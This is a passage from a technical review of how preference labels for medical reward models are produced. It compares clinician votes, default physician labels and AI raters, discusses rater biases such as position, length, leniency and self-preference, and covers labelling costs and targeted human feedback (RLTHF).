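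Elhassan and colleagues' second argument avoids this problem by looking within single comparisons. For 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, they had the clinician's vote, the same clinician's scores for both replies and the other features they needed. They report that the chosen reply scored no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes, including 4.0% in which it scored worse, so the other 42.0% were ties. The table shows how often the chosen reply scored better, the same or worse on each criterion. Its last column excludes ties and gives the share of votes that went to the higher-scoring reply.

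| Criterion | Chosen reply scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen reply scored lower | Vote matches score, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they voted for the safer reply 93% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The argument for that claim relies mostly on ties in harmlessness scores, which are common on a five-point scale. For example, if half of all replies score +1, a quarter score 0 and a quarter score +2, two replies with independent scores would tie 37.5% of the time, even if every clinician cared only about safety.

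The 93% may still be too high. The same person gave the vote and the scores, so a clinician who liked a reply may have scored it generously on everything. The figure also doesn't account for dangers that the clinician missed.

The third argument concerns which features predict the votes. Elhassan and colleagues fitted one statistical model that predicts votes from differences in accuracy and harmlessness scores, and another that uses "surface" features, namely length and the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than a coin flip and 1 for perfect prediction. The surface-feature model reached 0.588 and the accuracy and harmlessness model 0.551, which means they gave the clinician's actual choice an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 75% and 73%, respectively. Refusals and advice to seek further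 care had almost no predictive value.

This small difference depends on which features count as surface features. A reply to the feverish child's parent that leaves out the warning signs is both incomplete and less safe. Unclear wording can also make a reply less safe if it leads a patient to misread a dose. Of the three surface features, only length is clearly superficial, and Elhassan and colleagues do not report how well length alone predicts votes.

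The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since all features together reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate values. Surface features added 0.180 to what the safety ratings explained, and the safety ratings, together with the negligible refusal features, added 0.143 to what the surface features explained. Each group therefore explains something the other does not, but most of what either explains could be credited to the other.

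MedArena's results suggest that style is less of a problem, at least for ranking models. Preferred replies were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length no longer had a significant effect once Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting, citations and the models' overall quality. Model ratings with and without these controls correlated at 0.96.

A reward model, however, learns from individual replies, and formatting still predicted individual votes. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text, relative to the other reply, multiplied a reply's odds of winning by about 1.9, while lists lowered the odds. It is hard to say whether this is a bias, since bold text might help a busy reader find the dose. Outside medicine, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes on a French chatbot comparison site, notes that an earlier style adjustment on a similar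 site likewise could not separate bias from a real sign of quality.

MOOVE's data suggest that ties on safety are a bigger problem for training a reward model than outright errors about it. Clinicians rarely chose a reply that they themselves considered more harmful. But in about two-fifths of votes, harmlessness scores did not distinguish the replies, so clinicians chose on other grounds, sometimes accuracy or reasoning. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen reply had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria, and a reward model trained on those votes could learn mostly about presentation.

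### Flipping votes that contradict safety scores

If a clinician prefers reply A but gives reply B a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing the vote. Refitting the Bradley-Terry model to the corrected votes moves several cautious models up the ranking and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones down.

Developers could apply the same rule to a reward model's training data, but most of the problem would remain. Contradictions on harmlessness and accuracy affect at most 6.1% of the votes in the smaller dataset. The rule does not address ties, which are far more common and in which surface features can have more influence on the vote.

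The rule also handles conflicts between accuracy and harmlessness badly, because it reverses the clinician's vote whichever reply they choose. Suppose reply A is more accurate and reply B is less harmful. The rule reverses a vote for A because B scored higher on harmlessness, and it reverses a vote for B because A scored higher on accuracy.

The scores that changed the votes are also the measure of safety, so the new ranking is not independent evidence that the repair works. Elhassan and colleagues did not train a reward model on the flipped votes. A more cautious version would reverse a vote only when the chosen reply fails on harmlessness and the other passes, and would send other contradictions to a second clinician. Ties in the safety scores could stay as they are, but the voting form could include a tie option so that clinicians need not invent a preference.

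### Default labels and the authorship shortcut

PrivMedChat trains its reward model entirely on default labels, which mark the physician's reply as preferred without comparing the two replies. Bhujel took the physicians' replies from MedDialog, a collection of online consultations, and instructed Llama 3.1 8B to write the rejected replies briefly and without a detailed list of possible diagnoses. This produced 27,410 training pairs.

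A physician's reply is not always better than an AI's. In Brooks and colleagues' survey, physicians preferred GPT-4's reply to a verified physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons, so labeling the physician's reply as better by default would have contradicted their votes 79% of the time. This is a harsher test than PrivMedChat's data would face, because GPT-4's replies were meant to be good, whereas Bhujel's generator was instructed to give vague ones. But a physician's reply can still be poor even when the AI's is made weaker.

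Some of the physician replies that Bhujel prints as references are poor. One patient, newly diagnosed with breast cancer, asks whether to get a second opinion. The reply lists symptoms of breast cancer and says the writer learned about them in classes at the office. Another patient with a slipped disc reports fever, numbness in one leg and extreme pain, a combination that can indicate a spinal infection and needs urgent assessment. The physician recommends nerve-pain drugs and bed rest and does not mention the fever. These examples come from the test set, but the training pairs come from the same collection, and such replies would be labeled as preferred in them.

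Even when the physician's reply is better, the reward model may learn to recognise who wrote it rather than which advice is better. AMIE's developers restyled its cardiology answers because of the same risk. On consultation sites, physicians' replies may be recognisable by greetings, abbreviations or misspellings that a language model seldom produces. A reward model that relies on these clues would also do well on held-out pairs built the same way, because the same clues identify the preferred reply. During reinforcement learning, the policy could then raise its reward by copying a physician's greeting without improving its advice.

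PrivMedChat's filters remove some clues to which reply the physician wrote and may strengthen others. Bhujel limited the generated replies to matched lengths and removed refusals such as "I am an AI", since both length and refusals would have revealed which reply was generated. But he also discarded pairs whose replies were very similar in meaning, and these often require a reward model to detect a small clinical difference. An optional filter kept only pairs in which the physician's reply scored clearly higher on a formula that included the density of medical terms, which would make medical vocabulary a reliable sign of the preferred reply.

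It is unclear how much the reward model relied on such clues, because Bhujel reports neither its accuracy nor any check of the pairs by clinicians. All four printed replies from the finished model open with a greeting and a line about understanding the patient's concern, but supervised fine-tuning on the same physicians' replies could have taught it that habit before the reward stage. For the patient with the slipped disc, the model's reply does not address the fever. It suggests ibuprofen and then naproxen or indomethacin, drugs of the same class that patients should not normally combine.

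On 400 test questions, a jury of three language models gave PrivMedChat a higher average overall score than a version without reinforcement learning (2.86 against 2.48). The reward stage may therefore have improved some replies. But the jury included no clinicians, and the scores do not show whether the improvement came from better medical judgment or from other features that the models scored highly.

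One way to keep a reward model from only learning to recognise physicians is to match the style of the two replies, as in AMIE's cardiology set, but this removes only the differences that the developers think of. Developers can also test the model on pairs in which the same author wrote both replies and clinicians chose the better one. A model that has only learned to recognise physicians should do little better than chance on these pairs.

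The other defence is to have clinicians compare a random sample of the pairs without knowing who wrote which reply. A sample of 200 would be enough for a rough estimate, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points if clinicians rejected the default winner in 15% of the pairs. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 2.5 minutes per comparison on MedArena, so one vote on each pair would take a little over eight hours. The developers could then discard the kinds of questions on which physicians' answers often lose, or replace the default labels there with real comparisons. The sample would not show whether the reward model uses authorship as a shortcut, so it complements the test on pairs by the same author.

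## Producing preferences with an AI rater and checking them

Default labels are cheap because nobody compares the two replies. An AI rater compares them for less than a cent per pair, so developers can label far more pairs than clinicians have time to read. However, a rater with a systematic bias repeats the same error across all of those pairs. Developers can remove some of these errors through how they query the rater and filter its answers. They can find the rest only by checking its labels against clinicians' judgments.

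### Writing the instructions

If the instructions only ask which reply is better, the rater relies on its own tendencies, so developers usually write out criteria. Palepu and colleagues did this for the evaluator that helped them design AMIE's planning agent. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a patient's case, reference guidelines, an expert's analysis and two treatment plans. They instructed it to write an analysis and then choose the better plan on each of nine criteria, such as the most appropriate investigations, the best follow-up and the greatest safety. Two of the criteria were about which plan was more detailed, which gives longer plans an advantage.

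A guideline or reference answer lets the rater check a reply against something other than its own knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI raters on medical text, and the rater received retrieved evidence, such as guidelines or patient records, in only six. References help most when a question has a definite answer. For the parent of the feverish child, a guideline can list the warning signs a reply should mention, but it may not settle whether the reply should start with questions or advice.

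Narrow yes-or-no questions are easier to apply consistently than broad ones. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven such questions about replies to users with psychosis. One asks whether the reply validates the user's delusion. Two people applied the questions to 64 replies, reached a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75 against the agreed labels, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. Developers still have to decide how much each question counts when they turn such answers into a preference.

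The rater can either choose between two replies or score each one separately. Comparing replies makes small differences easier to notice but allows position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because of its place in the prompt. Separate scoring avoids this but often produces ties, for example when the rater gives most replies a 6 or 7 out of 7.

### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they produced preferences for a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their AI rater was DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. None of the steps is specific to medicine, but a medical developer could use all of them:

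1. The rater compares the two replies four times, and each time a random draw decides which one comes first.
2. The developers average the four judgments.
3. They keep the pair only if the replies' scores differ by more than 1.
4. They make sure that preferred and rejected replies have comparable lengths across the whole dataset.

This produced 66,000 pairs for a reward model of helpfulness. For safety, Guo and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts whose replies were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". These labels can record that both replies in a pair are dangerous, which a preference cannot.

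Suppose the rater compares two replies to the feverish child's parent. Reply A asks how high the fever is and whether the child is drinking. Reply B explains how to manage a fever at home. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Query | First reply shown | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 6 | +2 |
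| 4 | B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 |

The average gap is 1.5, so the developers keep the pair and label A as preferred. The gap averages 2.5 when A comes first and 0.5 when B does, so coming first gives either reply an advantage of about one point. Each reply came first twice, so this effect cancels out in the average.

If the order is random in each of four queries, each reply comes first exactly twice in only 37.5% of pairs, and the same reply comes first every time in 12.5%. In those 12.5%, this rater would give two equally good replies an average gap of about one point, which is at the threshold. Using each order exactly twice would require no more queries and would cancel a constant position effect in every pair.

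The threshold removes pairs the rater scores similarly, where a small random error could reverse the label. But these pairs can contain the differences a medical reward model most needs to learn, such as a warning that appears in only one of two otherwise similar replies. A threshold of 1 is also much stricter on a five-point scale than on a ten-point one, so developers who copy the number should check how many pairs it removes.

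Length bias is harder to correct than position bias because developers can't swap the lengths of two replies as they can their order. Matching the average length of preferred and rejected replies stops the reward model from learning that longer is always better. It could still learn that longer is better for questions about drugs and shorter is better for small talk, since the two patterns can cancel in the average. Developers could match lengths within each type of question. But some longer replies are better because they contain a necessary warning, so strict matching also discards correct labels.

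### How closely AI raters match clinicians

None of these steps compares the labels with a clinician's judgment. In Li and colleagues' May 2026 review, 13 studies reported how often an AI rater agreed with experts, and the median was 0.83 (range 0.66 to 0.96). Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, with a median of 0.78 (range 0.59 to 0.88).

These medians come from a small share of the 134 studies, and researchers whose AI rater did poorly may be less likely to report its agreement. Many of the tasks were also easier to judge than dialogue. The highest agreement, 0.96, was on multiple-choice questions based on guidelines, while a study of mental-health counselling reached 0.73. Agreement was much lower in MeditronFO's comparisons of which reply was safer, both for the AI rater and among the clinicians.

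Agreement also depends on what counts as a match. In one study in the review, the AI rater agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is very easy when experts disagree. If three experts split two to one on a yes-or-no question, any answer matches at least one of them. If the rater and all three experts answered by flipping coins, the rater would match at least one expert 87.5% of the time and the majority 50% of the time. For preference labels, the majority is the more useful reference.

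A rater that does well on ordinary text can also do badly on text that researchers have deliberately altered. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators was a kappa of 0.78, but this fell to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. This matters because the policy will produce new kinds of mistakes during reinforcement learning, and a rater validated on earlier replies may miss them.

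The July 2026 German study by Philipp and colleagues has an unusually good baseline because ten physicians rated the same 200 questions. Comparing each physician with the consensus of the other nine gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best AI rater, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten. The next best, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 0.616, and the weakest, the small open model Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327.

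The baseline matters because a consensus averages out individual errors, so a physician usually agrees with it more than with another single physician. Gemini 3 Flash would seem to outperform the physicians if its agreement with the consensus were compared with their average kappa of 0.612 with one another, when it came close to a typical physician.

The result may not apply to dialogue. The answers were single words or short terms, and the raters saw a reference answer, so the task was closer to marking an exam than to choosing what to tell a patient next.

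Physicians and AI raters also behaved differently when a question was hard. Both could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini did not abstain on any of 19,000 answers. Developers therefore can't rely on a strong AI rater to flag the cases it is likely to get wrong, even when it is told it can abstain.

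### Leniency towards overconfident replies

A good average can hide errors that mostly go in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether AI raters notice when a reply is too confident. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, ask for the missing information or express suitable uncertainty, while a bad one would answer as if nothing were missing.

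The same four models rated all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians rated a blinded sample of 50. On that sample, the AI raters rated 66% to 84% of replies as handling the gap appropriately, while the stricter clinician rated 52% that way and the other 70%. The table uses the stricter clinician as the reference and shows where the other raters differed. Its counts are calculated from Afrasyab's published rates and agreement figures.

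| Rater | Replies approved, of 50 | Approved, of the 24 the stricter clinician rejected | Rejected, of the 26 the stricter clinician approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| Second clinician | 35 | 11 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 approved 17 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician considered overconfident. But the second clinician approved 11 of them, about as many as Gemini did and slightly more than Grok. The evidence of leniency is therefore strong for GPT-5.5, fairly strong for Claude Opus 4.8, and weak for Gemini and Grok. With only two independent clinicians, it is hard to tell which better represents the profession.

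The deletions were also crude, often cutting a message off mid-word and sometimes leaving a question that a model could still answer. From the sample, Afrasyab picked out 28 replies to clinical questions that had in fact lost important information. On these, the AI raters' average approval rate exceeded the human consensus by 29 percentage points, compared with 21 points on the full sample. Poorly made test cases therefore don't explain the leniency, although Afrasyab did this check himself and was one of the three raters behind the consensus.

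A rater that misses a particular fault does more harm than a lenient one that adds a point to every score, which leaves the preferences unchanged. Suppose one reply to the parent confidently diagnoses a viral infection and another first asks about the child's breathing. A rater that finds both acceptable has no safety reason to prefer the second, so it may choose by fluency or length. Afrasyab's raters judged replies one at a time, and they might notice overconfidence more easily in a reply shown beside a cautious one.

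Stricter instructions may help when an AI rater is too lenient. Li and colleagues describe an AI examiner in medical education that marked generously until researchers told it to be stricter. But stricter instructions won't give a rater the knowledge needed to recognise a danger.

### Favouring their own text

In the German study, four of five AI raters marked their own answers correct more often than raters from other model families did for the same answers, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often. In five of six comparisons between different models of the same family, the rater also favoured the other model's answers, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

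When several raters judge the same answers, a model's higher approval of its own answers cannot be due to their quality, but it could still be due to general leniency. Afrasyab separated this leniency from self-preference. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three raters approved an average of 70% of them. GPT-5.5 also approved other models' replies more often than the other raters did, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 16 to 11 points.

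That adjusted gap is uncertain, since the estimate for GPT-5.5 alone is compatible with no favouritism. Across all four models, Afrasyab found that ratings tended to be higher when the rater and the rated model shared a provider (p = 0.04). He had only one model per provider, so he could not tell whether a rater favours its provider's models in general or just its own text.

Even so, the choice of rater changed how safe GPT-5.5 appeared. The table gives the share of replies marked as overconfident when GPT-5.5 was the only rater and when each model's own rater was left out.

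| Model that replied | Rated by GPT-5.5 alone | Rated by the three other providers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 dropped from second to third place. Afrasyab writes in the abstract that the effect is large enough to change which model appears to over-commit least, but Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate both times.

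Written criteria do not remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias can significantly skew scores on HealthBench, where raters check replies against specific criteria. The effect was stronger for negative criteria, which describe something a reply should not do. This matters for medical use because many safety criteria are negative, such as not recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. Llama models showed no strong self-preference on HealthBench, so developers should measure the bias for the rater they plan to use.

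AMIE's plan evaluator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, may show both self-preference and length bias. Palepu and colleagues report that it preferred their Gemini-based agent's plans to the human experts' plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the criterion and the version of the agent. They shuffled the order of the plans, so position bias is an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that the evaluator is prone to favouring longer text and text like its own.

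Some of the preference may still reflect quality, since specialists in AMIE's consultation study also rated its first-visit plans above the physicians'. To separate quality from bias, clinicians would need to compare the same pairs of plans without knowing who wrote them, and Palepu and colleagues report no such comparison.

Palepu and colleagues used the evaluator mainly to choose between versions of their own agent. Gemini wrote all the versions, so a general preference for its text should matter less. Length bias could still affect the choice. The version that merges several drafts scored better, but the paper also notes that drafting makes plans more comprehensive. A rater biased toward long plans would score them higher even if the additions were unnecessary.

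The result also suggests a conflict within AMIE's training data. In the cardiology and breast cancer pairs, the human expert's answer is always labeled the winner by default. If Gemini had rated those pairs with the same tendencies, it might have chosen AMIE's answer in most of them. The winning reply can therefore depend on the source of the label, so it is worth measuring how often the two kinds of label agree on a shared set of pairs before combining them in one dataset.

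### Which errors the remedies reach

Repeating a query can expose an AI rater's random errors, which change from one query to the next, but not its systematic errors, which recur every time. For example, a rater might pick the better reply 80% of the time on nine out of ten pairs, with independent errors, but always pick the worse reply on the tenth because it is longer. If the rater is queried once per pair, 28% of the labels are wrong.

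Now suppose the developers query the rater four times and keep only the pairs on which it gives the same answer every time. They lose 59% of the ordinary pairs, but 99.6% of the ordinary labels that remain are correct. However, all the pairs with the length error survive, because the rater always gives the same answer on them, and their share of the data rises from 10% to 21%. The total error rate falls only from 28% to 22%, and nearly all the remaining errors teach the reward model to prefer longer replies.

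Each remedy therefore needs to match the error it is meant to reduce:

| Remedy | Reduces | Does not reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the query | Random error | Any consistent bias |
| Swapping the order | Position bias | Length bias, self-preference, leniency |
| Balancing lengths | Length bias | Preferences for fluency or formatting |
| Taking both replies from one model | Self-preference within the pair | Length bias, leniency |
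| Using another provider's rater | Self-preference | Errors common to many models |
| Adding raters to a panel | Random error, habits of a single model | Errors common to many models |

Taking both replies in a pair from one model takes little extra work when developers already sample several replies from the policy. AMIE's developers used one model for both replies when comparing exam explanations and record summaries, but their dialogue pairs mixed replies from different models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes rated its own replies.

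Developers can also test the rater for biases directly. To measure position bias, they can swap the order of the replies and count how often the rater's preference changes. To measure length bias, they can pad a reply with sentences that add no information and see whether the rater prefers it to the original. In the review by Li and colleagues, only eight of the 134 studies took steps against position bias, such as swapping the order, although this bias arises only in studies that show the rater several replies at once.

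### Why agreement among AI raters is not validity

Panels of AI raters are a popular safeguard, but several models can make the same mistake. A standard formula estimates how many independent raters a panel is worth. For n raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the raters' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and all ten raters count in full. If ρ is 0.36, ten raters count as about 2.4 independent raters, and adding more can't raise that above 2.8.

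That correlation is realistic. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 rater configurations to check labels for online shopping, measured an average error correlation of 0.36, so its panel was worth about 2.6 independent raters. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, five raters from one family are worth 1.6 independent raters, and using five from different families raises that only to 2.1.

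AI raters tend to make the same errors on other tasks too, so a panel of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI raters on preference pairs, the kind of data a reward model uses, and found that together they were worth 3.5 independent raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2 on a text-labelling task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No rule for combining their votes could have recovered the right answer on those 51.

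Medical panels have gained little over their best member. Reese and colleagues found a kappa of 0.74 for the majority vote of three raters and 0.75 for the best rater alone. In the German study, Philipp and colleagues tried combinations of up to seven raters, and the best panel, which had five, reached 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose the panel on the same questions they used to score it. Li and colleagues report high agreement with experts for some panels, including 0.90 on lung cancer care, but comparing panels with single raters on different tasks can't show what the panels added.

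In Afrasyab's sample, the AI raters often missed the same problems, which made their unanimous approval look more reliable than it was. All four raters approved 31 of the 50 replies, and the stricter clinician rejected eight of those 31. If the raters had made their errors independently, at the rates in the table above, all four would have approved only about two of the replies that this clinician rejected.

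The stricter clinician approved 74% of the replies that all four AI raters approved, and 69% of those that the second clinician approved. By this measure, the panel's unanimous approval still predicted the stricter clinician's approval about as well as the second clinician's did. If the four raters had been independent, their agreement would have made the stricter clinician's approval nearly certain.

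The AI raters also agreed with one another more than with the clinicians. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 across the full set of replies, while each rater's kappa with either clinician was between 0.26 and 0.55 on the sample. The first figure shows that the labels were fairly reproducible, but it doesn't show that they were right about which replies are safe.

Clinicians can help find errors shared across the AI rater's labels by labelling some of the same pairs without seeing the rater's choices. Developers should compare the kappa between the rater and the clinicians with the kappa among the clinicians, and check whether the disagreements lean one way. If the rater picks the longer reply in 45 of 50 disagreements, it probably has a length bias relative to the clinicians, even if overall agreement is high. Clinicians can also favour longer replies, though, and the comparison will not reveal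 a bias that both share.

Developers can then use clinicians' labels to improve the rater's instructions. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, did this for an AI rater that scored second opinions on difficult cases from 0 to 3. An automated search tried many short additions to the instructions for each criterion and kept those that brought the scores closest to physicians' ratings. On cases held out from the search, the selected additions reduced the average error from 0.86 points to 0.78.

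Compared with the best starting instructions, the new ones cut the rater's error from 1.22 to 0.63 for factual accuracy and from 0.89 to 0.50 for management. The error for safety rose from 1.00 to 1.07, although it had fallen slightly on the cases used for the search. With only 30 cases held out, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the new instructions helped the rater judge safety. An average over all the criteria would have hidden this, so a medical developer needs to check safety separately before relying on an AI rater's labels.

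## Deciding which comparisons go to clinicians, and what it costs

Developers who have both clinicians and an AI rater need to decide which pairs each should label. The decision depends on how much a clinician's comparison costs and whether the developers can predict where the AI rater will be wrong.

### What a comparison costs

A clinician's comparison costs the time it takes multiplied by the clinician's pay rate, and both vary widely. In *MedSonor* (2026), which tests language models on cases with clinical audio, six physicians each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or about 45 seconds per comparison. Clinicians on MedArena took 2.5 minutes per comparison. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians took four minutes to rate a single answer to a patient's question on three qualities, so rating both answers in a pair would take about eight.

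*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests AI triage advice against physicians, paid physicians $200 an hour in the US and $125 elsewhere. The table combines these rates with the three times.

| Time per comparison | At $125 an hour | At $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | $1.56 | $2.50 |
| 2.5 minutes | $5.21 | $8.33 |
| 8 minutes | $16.67 | $26.67 |

Bologna and colleagues paid much less, hiring physicians on a freelance platform for $25 an hour. At that rate, an eight-minute comparison costs $3.33. Very quick comparisons may be less reliable. All six physicians in *MedSonor* made the same choice on only four of the 18 comparisons they shared, although slower physicians might have disagreed just as often.

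*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports the cost of an AI rater. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 30,780 judgments for $28.70, or about 0.09 cents each. The model checked replies against written criteria rather than comparing pairs of replies.

The estimates below rest on four assumptions:

- A clinician takes 2.5 minutes per comparison and earns $200 an hour.
- One clinician votes on each pair.
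- An AI comparison costs twice as much as a judgment in *JHealthBench-L*, because the rater reads two replies.
- The developers query the AI rater four times per pair, as in DeepSeek-R1's recipe.

A clinician's label then costs $8.33, roughly 1,100 times as much as an AI label at about 0.75 cents. An AI rater that reasons at length could cost ten times as much per label, but a clinician's label would still cost over 100 times more. The estimates exclude recruitment, training, platform fees and the cost of generating the replies.

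At these prices, the 470 dialogue pairs that clinicians compared for AMIE would take about 20 hours and cost $3,900. Labeling the other 2,184 pairs would cost $16 with AI and $18,200 with clinicians. The difference is modest for a large company, so clinicians' pay alone is a weak reason to use AI labels in a dataset this size. Pay matters more for 100,000 pairs, which would take clinicians over 4,000 hours and cost $833,000.

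Default labels can cost more than comparisons if experts have to write the winning answers. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes writing each set of scoring criteria. At $200 an hour, a treatment plan that took as long to write would cost $59, about seven times as much as a comparison.

### Rules for dividing the work

The simplest rule is to send clinicians a random sample. Because the sample represents the whole dataset, developers can use it to estimate how often the AI rater disagrees with clinicians and on what kinds of pairs. But if the two agree on 83% of pairs, about 83 of every 100 clinician votes only confirm a label the developers already had.

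Developers can instead divide the work by task, as Palepu and colleagues did when they left the labeling of AMIE's exam explanations and record summaries to Gemini. But if only the AI rater labels a task, developers don't find out how accurate its labels are.

It would be better to split the comparisons by how well the AI rater performs on each kind of judgment. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was correct and relevant. The physicians agreed much less on whether an answer communicated the risks, with a Randolph's kappa between 0.24 and 0.43, depending on the format, compared with 0.74 or more for correctness. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement by the number of categories alone. The AI rater could therefore take on more of the correctness judgments, while questions about risk would need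 several clinicians each.

Dividing comparisons by clinical risk accounts for the harm a wrong label could do. Suppose the AI rater is wrong on 5% of pairs about drug doses and 30% of pairs about small talk, and a mistake about a dose is ten times as harmful. The expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for a dose pair and 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 for a small-talk pair, so the dose pairs should go to clinicians first even though the AI rater is more accurate on them.

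The developers have to identify the risky pairs before anyone labels them, and a search for alarming words will miss some. The patient in PrivMedChat's test set with a slipped disc, fever and a numb leg asked what could look like a routine question about back pain. Looking at the replies too helps, for instance by flagging every pair in which only one reply sends the patient to hospital. Clinicians should also score the safety of both replies in these pairs, because Elhassan and colleagues found that a vote often reflects qualities other than safety.

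The fourth rule sends clinicians the pairs on which the AI rater is least certain. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best version of this rule for estimating an average, such as how often one model beats another. It sends each pair to the expensive rater with a probability proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that pair, and it always sends the most uncertain pairs. If the AI rater is wrong on 4% of easy pairs and 36% of hard ones, a hard pair should be three times as likely as an easy one to go to a clinician, since √0.36 is three times √0.04.

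In a test on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, this rule reached a target precision with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. However, both raters were AI models, and the developers had fine-tuned the cheap one to predict the expensive one's choices. The rule did only slightly better than random selection in another test, where people supplied the expensive labels by judging whether answers were correct and supported by a document. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a version with perfect knowledge of the cheap rater's errors would often have done much better, so the rule was limited by its estimate of uncertainty. AI raters may have the same problem in medicine, since Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in the German study, even on hard questions.

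### RLTHF: letting a reward model find the doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do not rely on the AI rater's own view of its certainty. They train a reward model on the AI labels and look for labels that don't fit what it has learned. RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and it works as follows:

1. An AI rater labels every pair.
2. The developers train a reward model on these labels.
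3. For each pair, they calculate the margin in favour of the reply the AI rater preferred. They rank the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest.
4. They flip the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone, because these labels contradict what the reward model learned from the rest.
5. People label the next region, where margins are low or moderately negative.
6. The developers train a new reward model on the human labels and the high-margin AI labels, leaving out many doubtful pairs in between. They repeat each human label four times in the data so that the AI labels don't drown it out.
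7. They rank the pairs again with the new reward model and repeat the cycle.

Margins fall steeply among the top-ranked pairs and then level off, and the developers set the cutoff for flipping labels by where they level off. If that happens at +2.5, for example, the developers flip every label with a margin below −2.5, and people start labelling from that cutoff.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two general datasets. HH-RLHF contains 161,000 pairs of replies from a chat assistant, and TL;DR contains 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the data. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%.

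They then used the final reward model to label the full dataset and trained a policy on those labels with DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the policy's replies to those of the model before preference training.

| Labels used | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
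| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF therefore did at least as well as full human labelling. The choice of pairs also mattered, because having humans label the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced a much smaller gain. When Xu and colleagues ran the cycle without any human labels, accuracy stayed near its starting level of about 75%.

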